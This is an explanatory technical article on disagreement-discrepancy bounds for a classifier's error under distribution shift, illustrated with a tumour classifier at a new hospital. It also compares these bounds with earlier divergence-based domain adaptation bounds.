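# Disagreement-discrepancy error bounds and the restricted critic class assumption

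## What is being bounded, and why are unlabeled data not enough?

A disagreement-discrepancy bound is an upper limit on how often a trained classifier errs on new, unlabeled data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) introduced it under the name DIS² in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. Distribution shift is any change between the data on which people train a model and the data on which they use it. An error rate measured before such a change may not hold after it. Users could estimate the new error rate by labeling some of the new data and counting the mistakes, but they often lack the time and expert help this requires. DIS² uses unlabeled data instead. The title includes "almost" because the bound is guaranteed only under an assumption about the true labels, the restricted critic class assumption, which unlabeled data cannot fully confirm.

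### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains microscope slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a test of distribution shift. The classifier labels each patch of 96 by 96 pixels "tumour" or "no tumour". According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the correct label is "tumour" if pathologists marked any pixel in the central 32-by-32 square as part of a tumour. The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from a different hospital.

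A standard network that Koh and colleagues trained misclassified 6.8% of held-out patches at the hospitals it was trained on and 29.7% at the new one. Both figures vary between training runs, with standard deviations of five to six percentage points. Staining is the most likely main cause of the gap, though patients and scanners also differ between hospitals. Part of the gap may also come from the new hospital's slides being harder for any classifier, since the comparison uses different slides, but the cause doesn't matter to a hospital that wants to know its error rate.

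The 70.3% could be measured only because pathologists had already annotated the new hospital's slides. A hospital that starts using the classifier has images from the first day, but confirmed diagnoses arrive much later, or never for most patches. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation for MRI, where a local hospital scans under its own protocol, may have no expert annotations, and cannot easily tell whether the model still works, so failures go unnoticed. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices, including changes over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

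Even a small labeled sample would allow a direct bound on the error. Suppose a pathologist labels 100 patches drawn at random from the new hospital's stream. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives 95% confidence that the true error is at most about 12 percentage points above the observed share of mistakes. With 500 labels the margin is about 5.5 points. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small labeled sample, between 25 and 500 patches in its Camelyon17 experiment, with a model's predictions on a much larger unlabeled pool. DIS² is for cases where such labels don't exist yet or never will.

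### Terms

The *source*, S, is the distribution of data the classifier was trained on, here patches from the three original hospitals. The *target*, T, is the distribution it is now applied to. Labeled samples are available from S, but only unlabeled inputs are available from T. The *deployed classifier*, ĥ, is the model whose target error is being bounded. It stays fixed, with no retraining or adaptation.

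The *true labeling*, y*, is the function that gives each input its correct label. Rosenfeld and Garg treat it as deterministic and use one function for both distributions, so a given image has a single correct label whichever hospital it comes from. (They note that the analysis extends to labels with some randomness in them.)

For two classifiers h and h′ and a distribution D, their *disagreement* is the share of inputs on which they predict different classes:

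ε_D(h, h′) = probability, for x drawn from D, that h(x) ≠ h′(x)

*Zero-one error* counts 1 for every wrong prediction and 0 for every right one, then averages. It is just disagreement with the true labeling, so the quantity to be bounded is

ε_T(ĥ) = ε_T(ĥ, y*)

Unlabeled inputs are enough to measure how much two models disagree on the target, but not to measure a model's error, because error is the model's disagreement with the true labeling function y*, which is unknown on the target.

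The neural network ĥ passes an image through a series of layers, and the numbers in the last hidden layer are its *features*. A final linear step turns the features into one score per class, called a *logit*, and ĥ predicts the class with the highest logit. The tumour classifier has two logits and typically hundreds of features or more.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the stain at the new hospital is so distinctive that no image could have come from both S and T. Now consider two possible true labelings that both match the pathologists' labels on every source image. In world A, the correct label of every target image is the one ĥ predicts, and in world B it is the opposite.

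The hospital has labeled source patches, unlabeled target patches, and the classifier ĥ. By construction, worlds A and B differ only in the target labels, which the hospital does not have, so all three are the same in both worlds. Any procedure that computes a number from them therefore gives the same number in A and B (or the same distribution of numbers, if it is randomized). Yet the target error of ĥ is 0% in A and 100% in B.

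An upper limit that is correct in both worlds has to be 100%. Allowing a small chance of failure does not help. If a procedure gives a correct limit with probability at least 95% whatever the truth is, it must output 100% at least 95% of the time in world B, where only 100% is correct. It then does so in world A as well. Settling for an approximate estimate does not help either, since any single estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the worlds. More unlabeled patches would not change this, because the argument holds even when the target distribution of images is known exactly.

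The data fit every target error rate from 0% to 100%, because the true labels could contradict the classifier on any share of the target images, such as the faintly stained ones. World B is the extreme case, where the labels match the pathologists' at three hospitals and contradict the classifier on every image at the fourth. This is biologically implausible, and Rosenfeld and Garg remark that if it ever happened, somebody would have observed a test accuracy of exactly 0%. It is reasonable to call some of these worlds implausible, but doing so is an assumption about labels that nobody has seen.

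Overlap between source and target narrows the range of possible target errors. If the same kinds of image occur in both and are labeled the same way, the source labels determine the labels of those images in the target, and only the labels of the remaining target images are unconstrained. Overlap is of limited help with images because the same image almost never appears twice, so using it requires a further assumption about which images are similar enough to share a label.

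### What the impossibility theorems establish

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used a pair of indistinguishable labelings to prove limits on *learning* under shift. Their learner receives labeled source data and unlabeled target data and must produce a classifier that does well on the target. They examined three assumptions that people commonly invoke:

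- Covariate shift: the probability of each label given the input is the same in source and target.
- Similar inputs: the unlabeled distributions are close, as measured by the classifiers under consideration.
- Small ideal joint error (λ): some single model in the class has low error on both source and target.

The popular assumption, covariate shift, helps very little. It holds in both world A and world B above because no input occurs in both distributions. In one of the paper's examples, twelve evenly spaced points on a line alternate between target and source, with every target point labeled 1 and every source point labeled 0. Covariate shift holds, and the two sets interleave, so they look alike to any classifier that cuts the line at one threshold. The paper's threshold rules predict 1 to the left of the cut and 0 to the right. Any such rule that makes no mistakes on the source gets at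 least five of the six target points wrong. With more points, spaced more closely, the target error approaches 100%.

The theorems generalize this. Covariate shift is not enough when combined with only similar inputs or only a small λ. In either case, for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, some labeling satisfies the assumptions but leaves the algorithm with a target error of at least 50%, with probability at least one half. An earlier result shows that similar inputs and a small λ are enough together, but λ includes a target error, so computing it requires target labels. Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

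Those results are about finding a good classifier. Estimating the accuracy of an existing classifier is in general no easier, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose an evaluator knows the labeled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, determines the target's label probabilities for every input. If the label probabilities are known, the error of any classifier can be computed from them. If two different sets of label probabilities fit, we can build a classifier that, wherever they differ, predicts a label that the first set makes less likely than the second does. Its error is strictly higher under the first set, and neither labeled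 source data nor unlabeled target data can show which set is true.

No single method therefore works for every kind of shift, as a simple example shows. Suppose we record only whether a patch is dark or pale, and the classifier labels dark patches as tumours and pale ones as healthy. At the source, half the patches are tumours, and 90% of tumour patches and 30% of healthy ones are dark. So 60% of source patches are dark, and the classifier's source error is 20%. At the new hospital, only 36% of patches are dark. If covariate shift explains the change, a dark patch still has a 75% chance of being a tumour and a pale one a 12.5% chance, so the target error is 17%. If instead tumours have become rarer while each class looks as it did before (the assumption known as label shift), tumours make up 10% of patches and the target error is 28%. The same unlabeled data are thus consistent with the classifier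 having improved or got worse.

Recent work still relies on either assumptions about the shift or labels from the target. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that research on label-free performance estimation has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of the shift, commonly that label probabilities given the input do not change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds a similar limit for a related task and recommends a labeled audit of the target when nothing restricts the shift.

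The impossibility proof by Garg and colleagues constructs a classifier to suit the ambiguity, which leaves open whether less knowledge is enough for a particular classifier ĥ. For an upper bound on its error rather than an exact figure, it may be enough to assume that the true labels are no worse for ĥ than some computable amount. This assumption is weaker than knowing the labels.

### Estimates, bounds and how to score them

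An *estimate* of target error is meant to be close to the truth on average, while an *upper bound* is meant not to be exceeded. Most label-free methods, including those based on the classifier's own confidence, produce estimates. Rosenfeld and Garg object that these estimates are good on average over many shifts but don't indicate whether the figure for any one shift is reliable, and that they tend to underestimate error most when the true error is high. A hospital faces only its own shift, so it needs to know whether the figure for that shift is reliable.

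A bound is *valid* if the true error does not exceed it, and *vacuous* if it is 100% or more. Validity alone is cheap, since "at most 100%" is always true. A useful bound has to be valid and also reasonably near the truth, so evaluations need more than one measure. Take four invented shifts:

| Shift | True error | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 24% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 34% |
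| 3 | 30% | 26% | 48% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 70% |

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the predicted and true error. It is 7.5 points for the estimate and 14 for the bound, so the estimate is much more accurate on this measure. *Coverage* is the share of shifts on which the true error does not exceed the predicted error, which is 25% for the estimate and 100% for the bound. *Average overestimation of accuracy* is the average size of the miss on the shifts where the prediction underestimates the error. The estimate does this on shifts 2, 3 and 4, by 3, 4 and 20 points, for an average of 9. The bound never does, so its value is zero.

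Which column is more useful depends on the user. Someone choosing among twenty classifiers may prefer the estimate, while someone deciding whether to let a classifier classify biopsies without human review will care about the fourth row.

DIS² addresses the last column. Rosenfeld and Garg propose training a second model, the critic, to agree with ĥ on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. They choose the critic from a deliberately simple class. The bound rises with the amount of target disagreement the critic can reach while still matching ĥ on the source. This relies on the assumption that ĥ's error increases no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic does.

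## How does a disagreeing critic yield an error bound?

The derivation uses one new quantity, the *disagreement discrepancy* of two classifiers, which is their disagreement on the target minus their disagreement on the source:

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

Swapping h and h′ does not change Δ. It can range from −1 to 1, and it is negative when the two models disagree less on the target than on the source. The classifier that calls dark patches tumours has a source error of 20%. Its discrepancy with the true labeling is −3 percentage points if covariate shift explains the new hospital's images (target error 17%) and +8 points if label shift does (28%). The same discrepancy is 29.7 − 6.8 = 22.9 points for the Camelyon17 network that Koh and colleagues trained.

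A copy of ĥ never disagrees with ĥ, so its discrepancy is zero. In a two-class problem, a model that always gives the opposite answer also has zero discrepancy, because it disagrees with ĥ on every image from both distributions. To have a high discrepancy, a model has to agree with ĥ on the source and disagree with it on the target.

### An identity for the target error

The target error of ĥ equals its source error plus the difference between the two:

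ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + [ε_T(ĥ) − ε_S(ĥ)]

Since error is disagreement with the true labeling y*, the bracket is Δ(ĥ, y*), and so

ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, y*)

This line is the whole proof of the lemma on which Rosenfeld and Garg build DIS². It holds exactly for every classifier and every shift. We cannot compute the target error from it directly, because Δ(ĥ, y*) contains the target error. But Δ(ĥ, y*) is the only unknown term, and we can compute the same discrepancy for any model we substitute for y*.

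The identity does require one labeling for both distributions. Suppose pathologists at the new hospital mark isolated tumour cells that the other three hospitals ignore, so that the same patch could have two different correct labels. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, work out this case. They let y* stand for the model in the class with the smallest sum of source error and target error, which is the ideal joint error λ. Applying the triangle inequality once on each distribution then gives

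ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, y*) + λ

For their practical method Mishra and Liu return to a shared labeling, which removes the unknown λ.

For images, sharing a labeling is a weaker requirement than it sounds. If no image can come from both distributions, a single function can follow one labeling convention on source images and another on target images, and the identity holds for that function. The next step may then fail, because such a function may have a larger disagreement discrepancy with ĥ than any simple critic does.

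### Replacing the true labeling with a critic

Let h′ be the critic. In symbols, the restricted critic class assumption is

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′)

Substituting this into the identity gives a bound in terms of the two distributions:

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + ε_T(ĥ, h′) − ε_S(ĥ, h′)

No term on the right involves a target label.

The critic does not have to resemble the true labels. It might call every pale patch a tumour, while the actual mistakes of ĥ are on blurred patches. The bound would still be correct as long as the critic's discrepancy is large enough, because the assumption only compares two numbers, regardless of which images produce them.

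Ideally h′ would be the critic in the class with the largest discrepancy. Finding that critic is computationally intractable, so Rosenfeld and Garg state their theorem for the critic that training returns, which makes the assumption slightly stronger.

The critics are linear functions of the features or logits of ĥ, and ĥ is itself one of them. The discrepancy of ĥ with itself is zero, so the best critic's discrepancy can't be negative. A bound computed from the best critic therefore never falls below the source error, even when the classifier has a lower error rate at the new hospital than at the old ones.

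### The theorem for finite samples

In practice we have n_S labeled source points and n_T unlabeled target points, and we compute averages over them. Write ε_Ŝ for a share measured on the source sample and Δ̂ for the discrepancy measured on both samples. Under the assumption about the critic, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_Ŝ(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) )

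The logarithm is natural. The square root is the *sampling term*, which allows for the chance that the samples make ĥ look better than it is.

The proof assigns a number to every data point. A source point x with label y gets 1/n_S if ĥ is wrong on it, minus 1/n_S if ĥ and the critic differ on it. There are five possible cases:

| Predictions at a source point | ĥ wrong? | ĥ and critic differ? | Value |
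|---|---|---|---|
| ĥ, critic and label all the same | no | no | 0 |
| ĥ and critic the same, label different | yes | no | +1/n_S |
| ĥ matches the label, critic differs | no | yes | −1/n_S |
| Critic matches the label, ĥ differs | yes | yes | 0 |
| ĥ, critic and label all different | yes | yes | 0 |

The last case can only occur with three or more classes. Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 preprint omits it from the list of cases, as does Mishra and Liu's restatement of the proof. The conference version of Rosenfeld and Garg's paper covers it by setting the value to 0 in all remaining cases, which does not change the theorem.

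A target point gets 1/n_T if ĥ and the critic differ on it, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the numbers for all source and target points gives

ε_Ŝ(ĥ) − ε_Ŝ(ĥ, h′) + ε_T̂(ĥ, h′)

which is the measured source error plus the measured discrepancy. The expected value of this sum is the same expression with the true distributions in place of the samples, and that is the right-hand side of the bound we want. What remains is to limit how far the expected value can lie above the observed sum.

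Hoeffding's inequality does this for independent variables with limited ranges. If variable i always lies in an interval of width c_i, the probability that the expected sum exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most

exp( −2t² / Σ c_i² )

A source value lies between −1/n_S and +1/n_S, so its width is 2/n_S. A target value lies between 0 and 1/n_T, so its width is 1/n_T. The squared widths add up to

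n_S · (2/n_S)² + n_T · (1/n_T)² = 4/n_S + 1/n_T = (n_S + 4n_T) / (n_S · n_T)

Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for t gives the sampling term.

The 4 is the square of the 2 in 2/n_S, which arises because each source point can raise the total through the source error or lower it through the source disagreement. Handling both in one variable still gives a smaller margin than bounding them separately. With 5,000 points from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the joint argument gives a margin of 4.8 percentage points. Separate Hoeffding margins for the source error, the source disagreement and the target disagreement, each with a third of the allowed failure probability, would add up to about 7.2 percentage points.

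### Why the critic needs data of its own

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a critic that does not depend on the points in the sample. If the critic was trained on those points, the values computed on them are no longer independent draws and the proof fails. The theorem statement in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) specifies separate samples, with one source sample and one target sample for fitting the critic and a second pair for computing the source error and the discrepancy.

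Skipping this step makes the bound much looser. Rosenfeld and Garg trained critics across their benchmark datasets with the loss they recommend, and the average discrepancy was 0.83 on the critics' training data but 0.33 on held-out data. Adding 83 percentage points to the source error instead of 33 makes most bounds nearly useless. The gap arises because a critic with many adjustable weights can learn to contradict ĥ on particular target images without finding a pattern that extends to new ones.

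That mistake makes the bound too high. Reusing the training data of ĥ is more dangerous because it can put the bound below the true error. A network usually makes fewer errors on images it was trained on than on new ones from the same hospitals, so the first term would be too small. If ĥ was also trained on unlabeled target images, as in some methods for adapting a network to a new domain, the target images used for the bound should also be ones left out of training.

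Overfitting lowers the bound even when the critic is evaluated on held-out images, because a critic that has mostly memorised its training images has a low discrepancy on new ones. This also makes it harder to satisfy the assumption that the true labeling's discrepancy is no higher than the critic's.

Researchers usually train several critics and keep the one with the highest discrepancy. Mishra and Liu choose from 30, as do Marchant and colleagues. The same held-out sample can be used to choose the critic and compute the bound, even though the chosen critic then depends on that sample. Whichever of the 30 has the highest discrepancy on the true distributions does not depend on the held-out sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The critic we keep has a measured discrepancy at least as high as that critic's, so the bound computed from it is at least as high too. The guarantee therefore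 holds with the same δ, with no correction for having tried 30 critics.

### A worked example

Suppose a tumour classifier has 8% error on held-out source patches. Its critic disagrees with it on 3% of held-out source patches and 25% of held-out target patches. Each held-out sample contains 5,000 patches, and δ = 0.01.

The measured discrepancy is 25 − 3 = 22 points. For the sampling term, log(1/0.01) is about 4.605, so

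√( (5,000 + 20,000) · 4.605 / (2 · 5,000 · 5,000) ) ≈ 0.048

The bound is 8% + 22% + 4.8%, or about 35%. If the assumption holds, the hospital can state with 99% confidence that the classifier is right on at least 65% of its patches.

The critic and the classifier disagree on 3% of source patches and 25% of target patches. DIS² adds this increase of 22 percentage points to the classifier's measured source error of 8%. It doesn't use the 25% alone because that would be the target error only if the critic were the true labeling, and the source error would then be 3% rather than 8%.

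Now suppose the new hospital can supply only 68 patches for evaluation, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 17 of them, again 25%. The first two terms stay the same, but the sampling term rises to about 19 points and the bound to 49%. Some of the target samples in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests were as small as 68, which they say is why their bound was far too pessimistic on some shifts.

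Here is the same example with other sample sizes:

| Source points | Target points | Sampling term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 points | 31.5% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.8 points | 34.8% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 8.0 points | 38.0% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 13.7 points | 43.7% |
| 5,000 | 68 | 18.9 points | 48.9% |

Because of the factor of 4, cutting the source sample to 500 increases the sampling term more than cutting the target sample to 500 does. With 5,000 source examples, even unlimited target images would only reduce the term to 4.3 percentage points. A hospital that collects thousands of unlabeled patches a week will soon gain more from extra held-out source labels than from more patches.

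These figures also assume independent draws, but patches from the same slide share a patient and a stain. 5,000 patches from a few slides can therefore provide much less information about the hospital's future patients than 5,000 patches from different people.

Part of the sampling term arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose: it uses only the range of each variable, not how often the variable is zero. In the example, at least 89% of the source values are zero. A normal approximation that accounts for this gives a margin of roughly 2 points instead of 4.8, and roughly 12 instead of 19 with 68 target patches. However, it is an approximation, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size.

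Reducing δ loosens the bound relatively little. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the sampling term by 1.22. When Rosenfeld and Garg made this change, the average distance between bound and true error rose from 15.0 to 17.4 points (excluding networks trained to make source and target look alike). If a 22% increase amounts to 2.4 points, the sampling term averaged about 11 points at δ = 0.01. By this rough calculation, most of the 15 points came from limited sample sizes rather than from critics that overstate the discrepancy.

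Marchant and colleagues report bounds for individual shifts, so we can split some real bounds into their parts. The rows below are for critics trained with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, with one run per shift. The third column is the uncapped bound minus the discrepancy.

| Shift | Critic's discrepancy | Source error plus sampling term | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), frost added | 15.5 | 11.0 | 26.5% | 16.9% |
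| CIFAR-10, pixelated | 36.9 | 11.0 | 47.9% | 32.0% |
| Living17 (kinds of animal), new subtypes | 39.0 | 45.9 | 84.9% | 69.5% |
| OfficeHome (household objects), product photos to art | 91.0 | 21.9 | 100% | 45.7% |

All four bounds are valid. On Living17, source error and the sampling term alone contribute 46 percentage points to the bound. On OfficeHome, the critic agrees with the classifier on product photos but disagrees with it on nearly all the artworks, so the bound exceeds 100% and is vacuous.

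### Which step is assumed

The argument has three steps, and only one of them is open to doubt:

- **The identity** ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, y*) is proved. It requires only a shared labeling.
- **The inequality** Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′) is assumed.
- **The step from distributions to samples** is proved, with probability at least 1 − δ, for independent draws that had no part in training ĥ or the critic.

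Because the identity is exact, the bound on the true distributions holds if and only if the assumption does, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out. The theorem therefore restates the bound on target error as a comparison between the true labeling and a model we can inspect, rather than deriving it from some milder condition, and then adds a proven allowance for sampling. The restatement is useful because people can have reasons for or against the comparison before they see any target labels.

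The standard bound given in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) does not need this assumption. It adds two terms to the source error: the largest value of the same signed discrepancy over a class of models, and the ideal joint error λ. The bound holds for any labeling, but λ is again unknown. DIS² has no such term, so it gives users an actual number, but that number is wrong if the assumption fails.

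The 99% in the example accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for the chance that the assumption is false. Suppose the classifier's true target error is 40%. The true labeling then has a discrepancy of 32 percentage points, but the critic reached only 22, so the assumption is false. With 5,000 samples from each distribution, the bound is 35%, which is below the true error, and with 50,000 it falls further, to 31.5%. With 68 target patches, the bound is 49%, which is valid only because the sampling term is large enough to cover the critic's shortfall.

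## How does it differ from earlier divergence bounds?

Since 2006, theorists have bounded target error by the source error plus a measure of how far apart source and target are. These measures differ mainly in what they take a maximum over. The loosest is the *total variation distance*, which is the share of target images that fall in a set minus the share of source images that do, maximized over all possible sets of images.

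The images that ĥ gets wrong form one such set, so under a shared labeling the error of ĥ cannot rise by more than this distance. That bound is always correct, but it is useless for images, because if no image can come from both distributions, the distance is 1 and the bound is at least 100%. To get a smaller bound, we have to consider fewer sets.

### Can a model tell source from target?

In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, considered only the sets that some model in a chosen class H can pick out. With two classes, a model h picks out the inputs it labels 1. The *H-divergence* is the largest difference between the target share and the source share of such a set, ignoring the sign. (Their papers double it, so that it runs from 0 to 2. The figures here run from 0 to 1.)

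To estimate the H-divergence, we label every source image 0 and every target image 1, and train a model from H to tell them apart. If the best such model has error rate e on an even mixture of source and target images, the H-divergence is 1 − 2e. It is 0 when no model in H beats guessing and 1 when some model in H separates the two sets perfectly.

Separating the two domains is usually easy. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program on *Wall Street Journal* text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then applied it to biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, the estimated divergence was 0.90, but the program's error on the abstracts was 25.3%. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy* (2018), Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues compared plain handwritten digits with ten sets of digits from a related collection, five of which they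 had corrupted with noise. The H-divergence was 1 for all ten sets, so it could not rank the clean sets above the noisy ones.

A more basic problem with H-divergence is that it can also be too small. Suppose the inputs are points in a square, and each model divides the square with a straight line. Source points fill the upper-right and lower-left quarters evenly, and target points fill the other two. Let ĥ label the left half 0 and the right half 1, while the correct labels are 0 for the bottom half and 1 for the top. Then ĥ has 0% error on the source and 100% on the target. But no straight line separates source from target well, so the H-divergence is only one third. Even doubled, it is too small for the 2006 theorem to hold here. Kuroki and colleagues likewise note that there is no known bound on target error in terms of H-divergence.

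### The worst pair of models, and λ

The example fails because the errors of ĥ lie where two models disagree, and a single straight cut cannot pick out that region. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) therefore took the maximum over regions of disagreement and called the result the *HΔH-divergence*, where HΔH is the set of all regions on which some two models in H differ. Written with the disagreement discrepancy, this divergence is the largest |Δ(h, h′)| over all pairs h and h′ in H. In the square it equals 1, as it should.

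Their bound also adds the ideal joint error λ. If h* is the model in H that attains it, then

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

For any ĥ in H, the bound is then

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + max |Δ(h, h′)| + λ

The proof has three steps, and λ enters in two of them:

1. ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(ĥ, h*). Wherever ĥ is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. ε_T(ĥ, h*) ≤ ε_S(ĥ, h*) + max |Δ(h, h′)|. This follows from the definition of the maximum.
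3. ε_S(ĥ, h*) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + ε_S(h*). Wherever ĥ and h* disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong.

If the best joint model errs on 4% of patches at the old hospitals and 9% at the new one, λ is 13 percentage points. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to compute λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments with product reviews, they judged λ negligible and left it out.

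Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the worst-pair idea to other losses, such as squared error in regression. For zero-one error, their *discrepancy distance* is the same as the HΔH-divergence. Their bound differs in its other terms, replacing λ with the target error of the best target model in the class plus the disagreement between the best source model and the best target model. This can be much tighter. If the class contains only one model and it has the same error on both distributions, the λ bound is three times that error plus the discrepancy, while theirs is that error plus the discrepancy. Neither bound is always tighter, and both contain terms that require target labels.

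Even without the unknown terms, the worst pair is a poor basis for a bound on a deep network, for three reasons.

- **The maximum is usually close to 1.** The more flexible the class, the easier it is to find two models that agree on the source and disagree on the target. Neither of them has to resemble ĥ.
- **Nobody can compute it at scale.** Finding the best linear separator is already intractable in general, so training gives only a lower limit on the divergence, where a valid bound needs an upper one. Kuroki and colleagues worked out a relaxed method for the worst pair, but its cost grows with the eighth power of the amount of data. Doubling the data multiplies the cost by about 256.
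- **The sampling term is enormous.** The theorem has to hold for every pair of models at once, so the term grows with the size of the class. For linear models on 512 features, with 5,000 images from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues gives about 550 percentage points. Bringing it down to 10 points would take roughly 30 million images from each. With 5,000, the sampling term of DIS² is 4.8 points, because it covers only one critic.

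In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) used image classification tasks to evaluate the existing bounds that looked most usable, and found that all of them were vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the sampling terms, particularly their interaction with the measure of shift. They got much better guarantees by combining the bounds with PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds the average error of randomly chosen models and adapts to the data.

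### Fixing one model

Step 2 of the proof makes the bound looser than necessary by replacing the discrepancy of one pair, ĥ and h*, with the largest discrepancy over all pairs. Since we know ĥ, we can hold it fixed and maximize over the other model only.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, did this. Their *disparity discrepancy* has no absolute value, and for the classifier ĥ it is exactly

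max over h′ in H of Δ(ĥ, h′)

The maximised disagreement discrepancy predates 2023, although Rosenfeld and Garg introduce Δ as a new concept. Zhang and colleagues instead used it to train better networks, looking for features that make the discrepancy small. They replaced the zero-one count with a margin loss, which also penalises predictions that are right by only a small margin. Their bound on target error still adds a margin version of λ. They choose the classifier by training against the bound, so its sampling terms still have to cover every classifier in the class.

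Kuroki and colleagues instead held h_S fixed, the model in H with the lowest source error. Their *source-guided discrepancy* is the largest |Δ(h, h_S)| over h in H. It cannot exceed the worst-pair discrepancy because it is a maximum over fewer pairs.

In binary classification, the absolute value in the source-guided discrepancy often makes no difference compared with the disparity discrepancy. Flipping all of a critic's predictions swaps agreements and disagreements, which reverses the sign of Δ. If the model class contains the flipped version of every model, as the class of linear models does, the largest signed value equals the largest absolute value. The source-guided discrepancy is then the maximised Δ for a deployed classifier that is the best source model in the class.

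With two classes, this divergence is also simple to estimate. Kuroki and colleagues train a source classifier, label every source input with the classifier's prediction and every target input with the opposite of its prediction, and then fit a second model to all of these labels. The second model acts as a critic, though they don't call it one. When they use a standard support vector machine, the computation grows with the cube of the amount of data.

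They also built an example to show why it matters which sets the maximum covers. A linear classifier trained on source 1 makes no mistakes on the target, while one trained on source 2 gets 49% wrong:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target error after training on it | 0% | 49% |
| H-divergence from the target | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Source-guided discrepancy | 0.27 | 0.49 |

The source-guided discrepancy correctly ranks source 1 as closer to the target than source 2. H-divergence reverses this ranking because source 1 is easier to tell apart from the target, though in a direction that has little to do with the labels.

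However, to bound target error, Kuroki and colleagues must also add the disagreement on the target between the best source model and the best target model, which again depends on target labels. Stavropoulos (November 2026) replaces the discrepancy with the condition that, for every model f in the class, the disagreement between ĥ and f on the target exceeds f's *source error* by at most a small amount. If this holds, setting f = h* and applying the triangle inequality once shows that the target error of ĥ is at most λ plus that small amount. Checking the condition requires only labeled source data and unlabeled target data, but the bound still includes λ.

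### Stand-ins for the true labels

Another way to shrink the maximum is to admit only critics that are themselves likely to be right on the target. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, call these *check models*. For a set P of check models, they prove that

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ max over h′ in P of ε_T(ĥ, h′) + min over h′ in P of ε_T(h′)

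The first term is the largest disagreement between ĥ and any check model on the target, which can be computed without labels. The second is the target error of the best check model, which can't be computed without target labels. Chuang and colleagues assume the second term is small and report the first alone as an estimate of ĥ's target error. They also show that this estimate is off by at most the target error of the worst check model. P should therefore contain at least one model with low target error and none with high target error.

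P consists of domain-invariant models, which map source and target inputs to similar features. A model qualifies if its source error plus a multiple of the distance between its source and target features is below a threshold. The method starts with such a model and trains it to disagree with ĥ on the target, with a penalty for exceeding the threshold.

They tested this on ordinary source-trained classifiers, with twelve source-target pairs of digit datasets and six pairs of object datasets. The figures are average distances from the true error, in percentage points:

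| Method | Digits | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Check models | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Worst-pair bound, leaving out λ | 45.0 | 28.1 |
| Drop in the classifier's confidence | 40.6 | 10.6 |

The worst-pair figure tended to be too high, even with the class restricted to models with low source error. The confidence method mostly underestimated the error.

The weak point is the choice of P. Features can match wrongly across the two distributions, for example when source circles line up with target squares. Chuang and colleagues give an example in which a sufficiently flexible network aligns the two distributions perfectly and makes no source errors, but gets every target label wrong. Restricting the network to linear features removes the problem. On real digits, target error first fell and then rose as they added layers to the part of the network that computes the features. Users therefore have to choose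 how flexible the check models may be, and the natural way to choose is by target error.

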